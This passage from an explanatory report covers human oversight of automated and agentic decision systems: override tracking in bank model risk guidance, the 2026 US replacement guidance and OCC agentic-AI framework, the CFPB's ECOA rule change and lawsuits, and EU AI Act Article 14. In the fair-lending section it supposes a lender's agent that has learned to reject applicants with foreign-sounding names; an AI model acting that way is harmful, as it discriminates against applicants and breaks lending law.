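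The retailer should also decide in advance when to return a segment to staff. For instance, it could rerun the frozen set on each new version of the underlying model and put any segment that fails a release condition back into a parallel run.

### Rules for banks and lenders, and the EU AI Act

Banking has the most detailed official advice on what to do when people overrule a model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were to track these overrides and the reasons for them. According to the FDIC's copy, a model often needs revision if people frequently need to override it or if their overrides consistently improve the results. Checking whether overrides improve the results is more useful than counting them, because a low override rate proves little.

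The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies in April, replaced that guidance and doesn't mention overrides. The agencies still expect banks to monitor their models, but the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the companion notice from the regulator of national banks, also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

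The OCC partly filled the gap on November 4, 2026, with a framework for examiners reviewing banks' use of generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that it creates no new requirements. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the framework suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible harm grows, and that a bank may describe in testable terms what an agent can do alone. An action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), says that US agencies are already asking how banks limit, approve and audit their agents' decisions.

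US fair-lending law has changed more sharply, and the change affects any lender with a rule like the photo rule. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a neutral rule could once be discriminatory because of its effects alone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this "effects test" in April 2026. The accounting firm KPMG notes that lenders are still banned from treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender whose agent had learned to reject foreign-sounding names would still be breaking the law.

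The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026, and two lawsuits are challenging it. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the plaintiffs in the first suit didn't ask the court to suspend the rule, and the written arguments run until January 12, 2027. Perera (2026) reports in *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* that the CFPB defended the rule in November. Rouzer (2026) announced the second suit on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

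National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* argues that if the courts strike the rule down, lenders who relied on it in good faith may be protected for what they did in the meantime. That protection wouldn't cover later decisions, and states can go further than federal law. New Jersey has its own rule on discriminatory effects, which mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). So a lender still has good reason to measure its agent's decisions by group.

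The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or price their life or health insurance, but not ordinary refund decisions. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist over-relying on it, overrule its output and stop it. The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027. A company that sells or uses such a system in the EU therefore needs to confirm which date applies.
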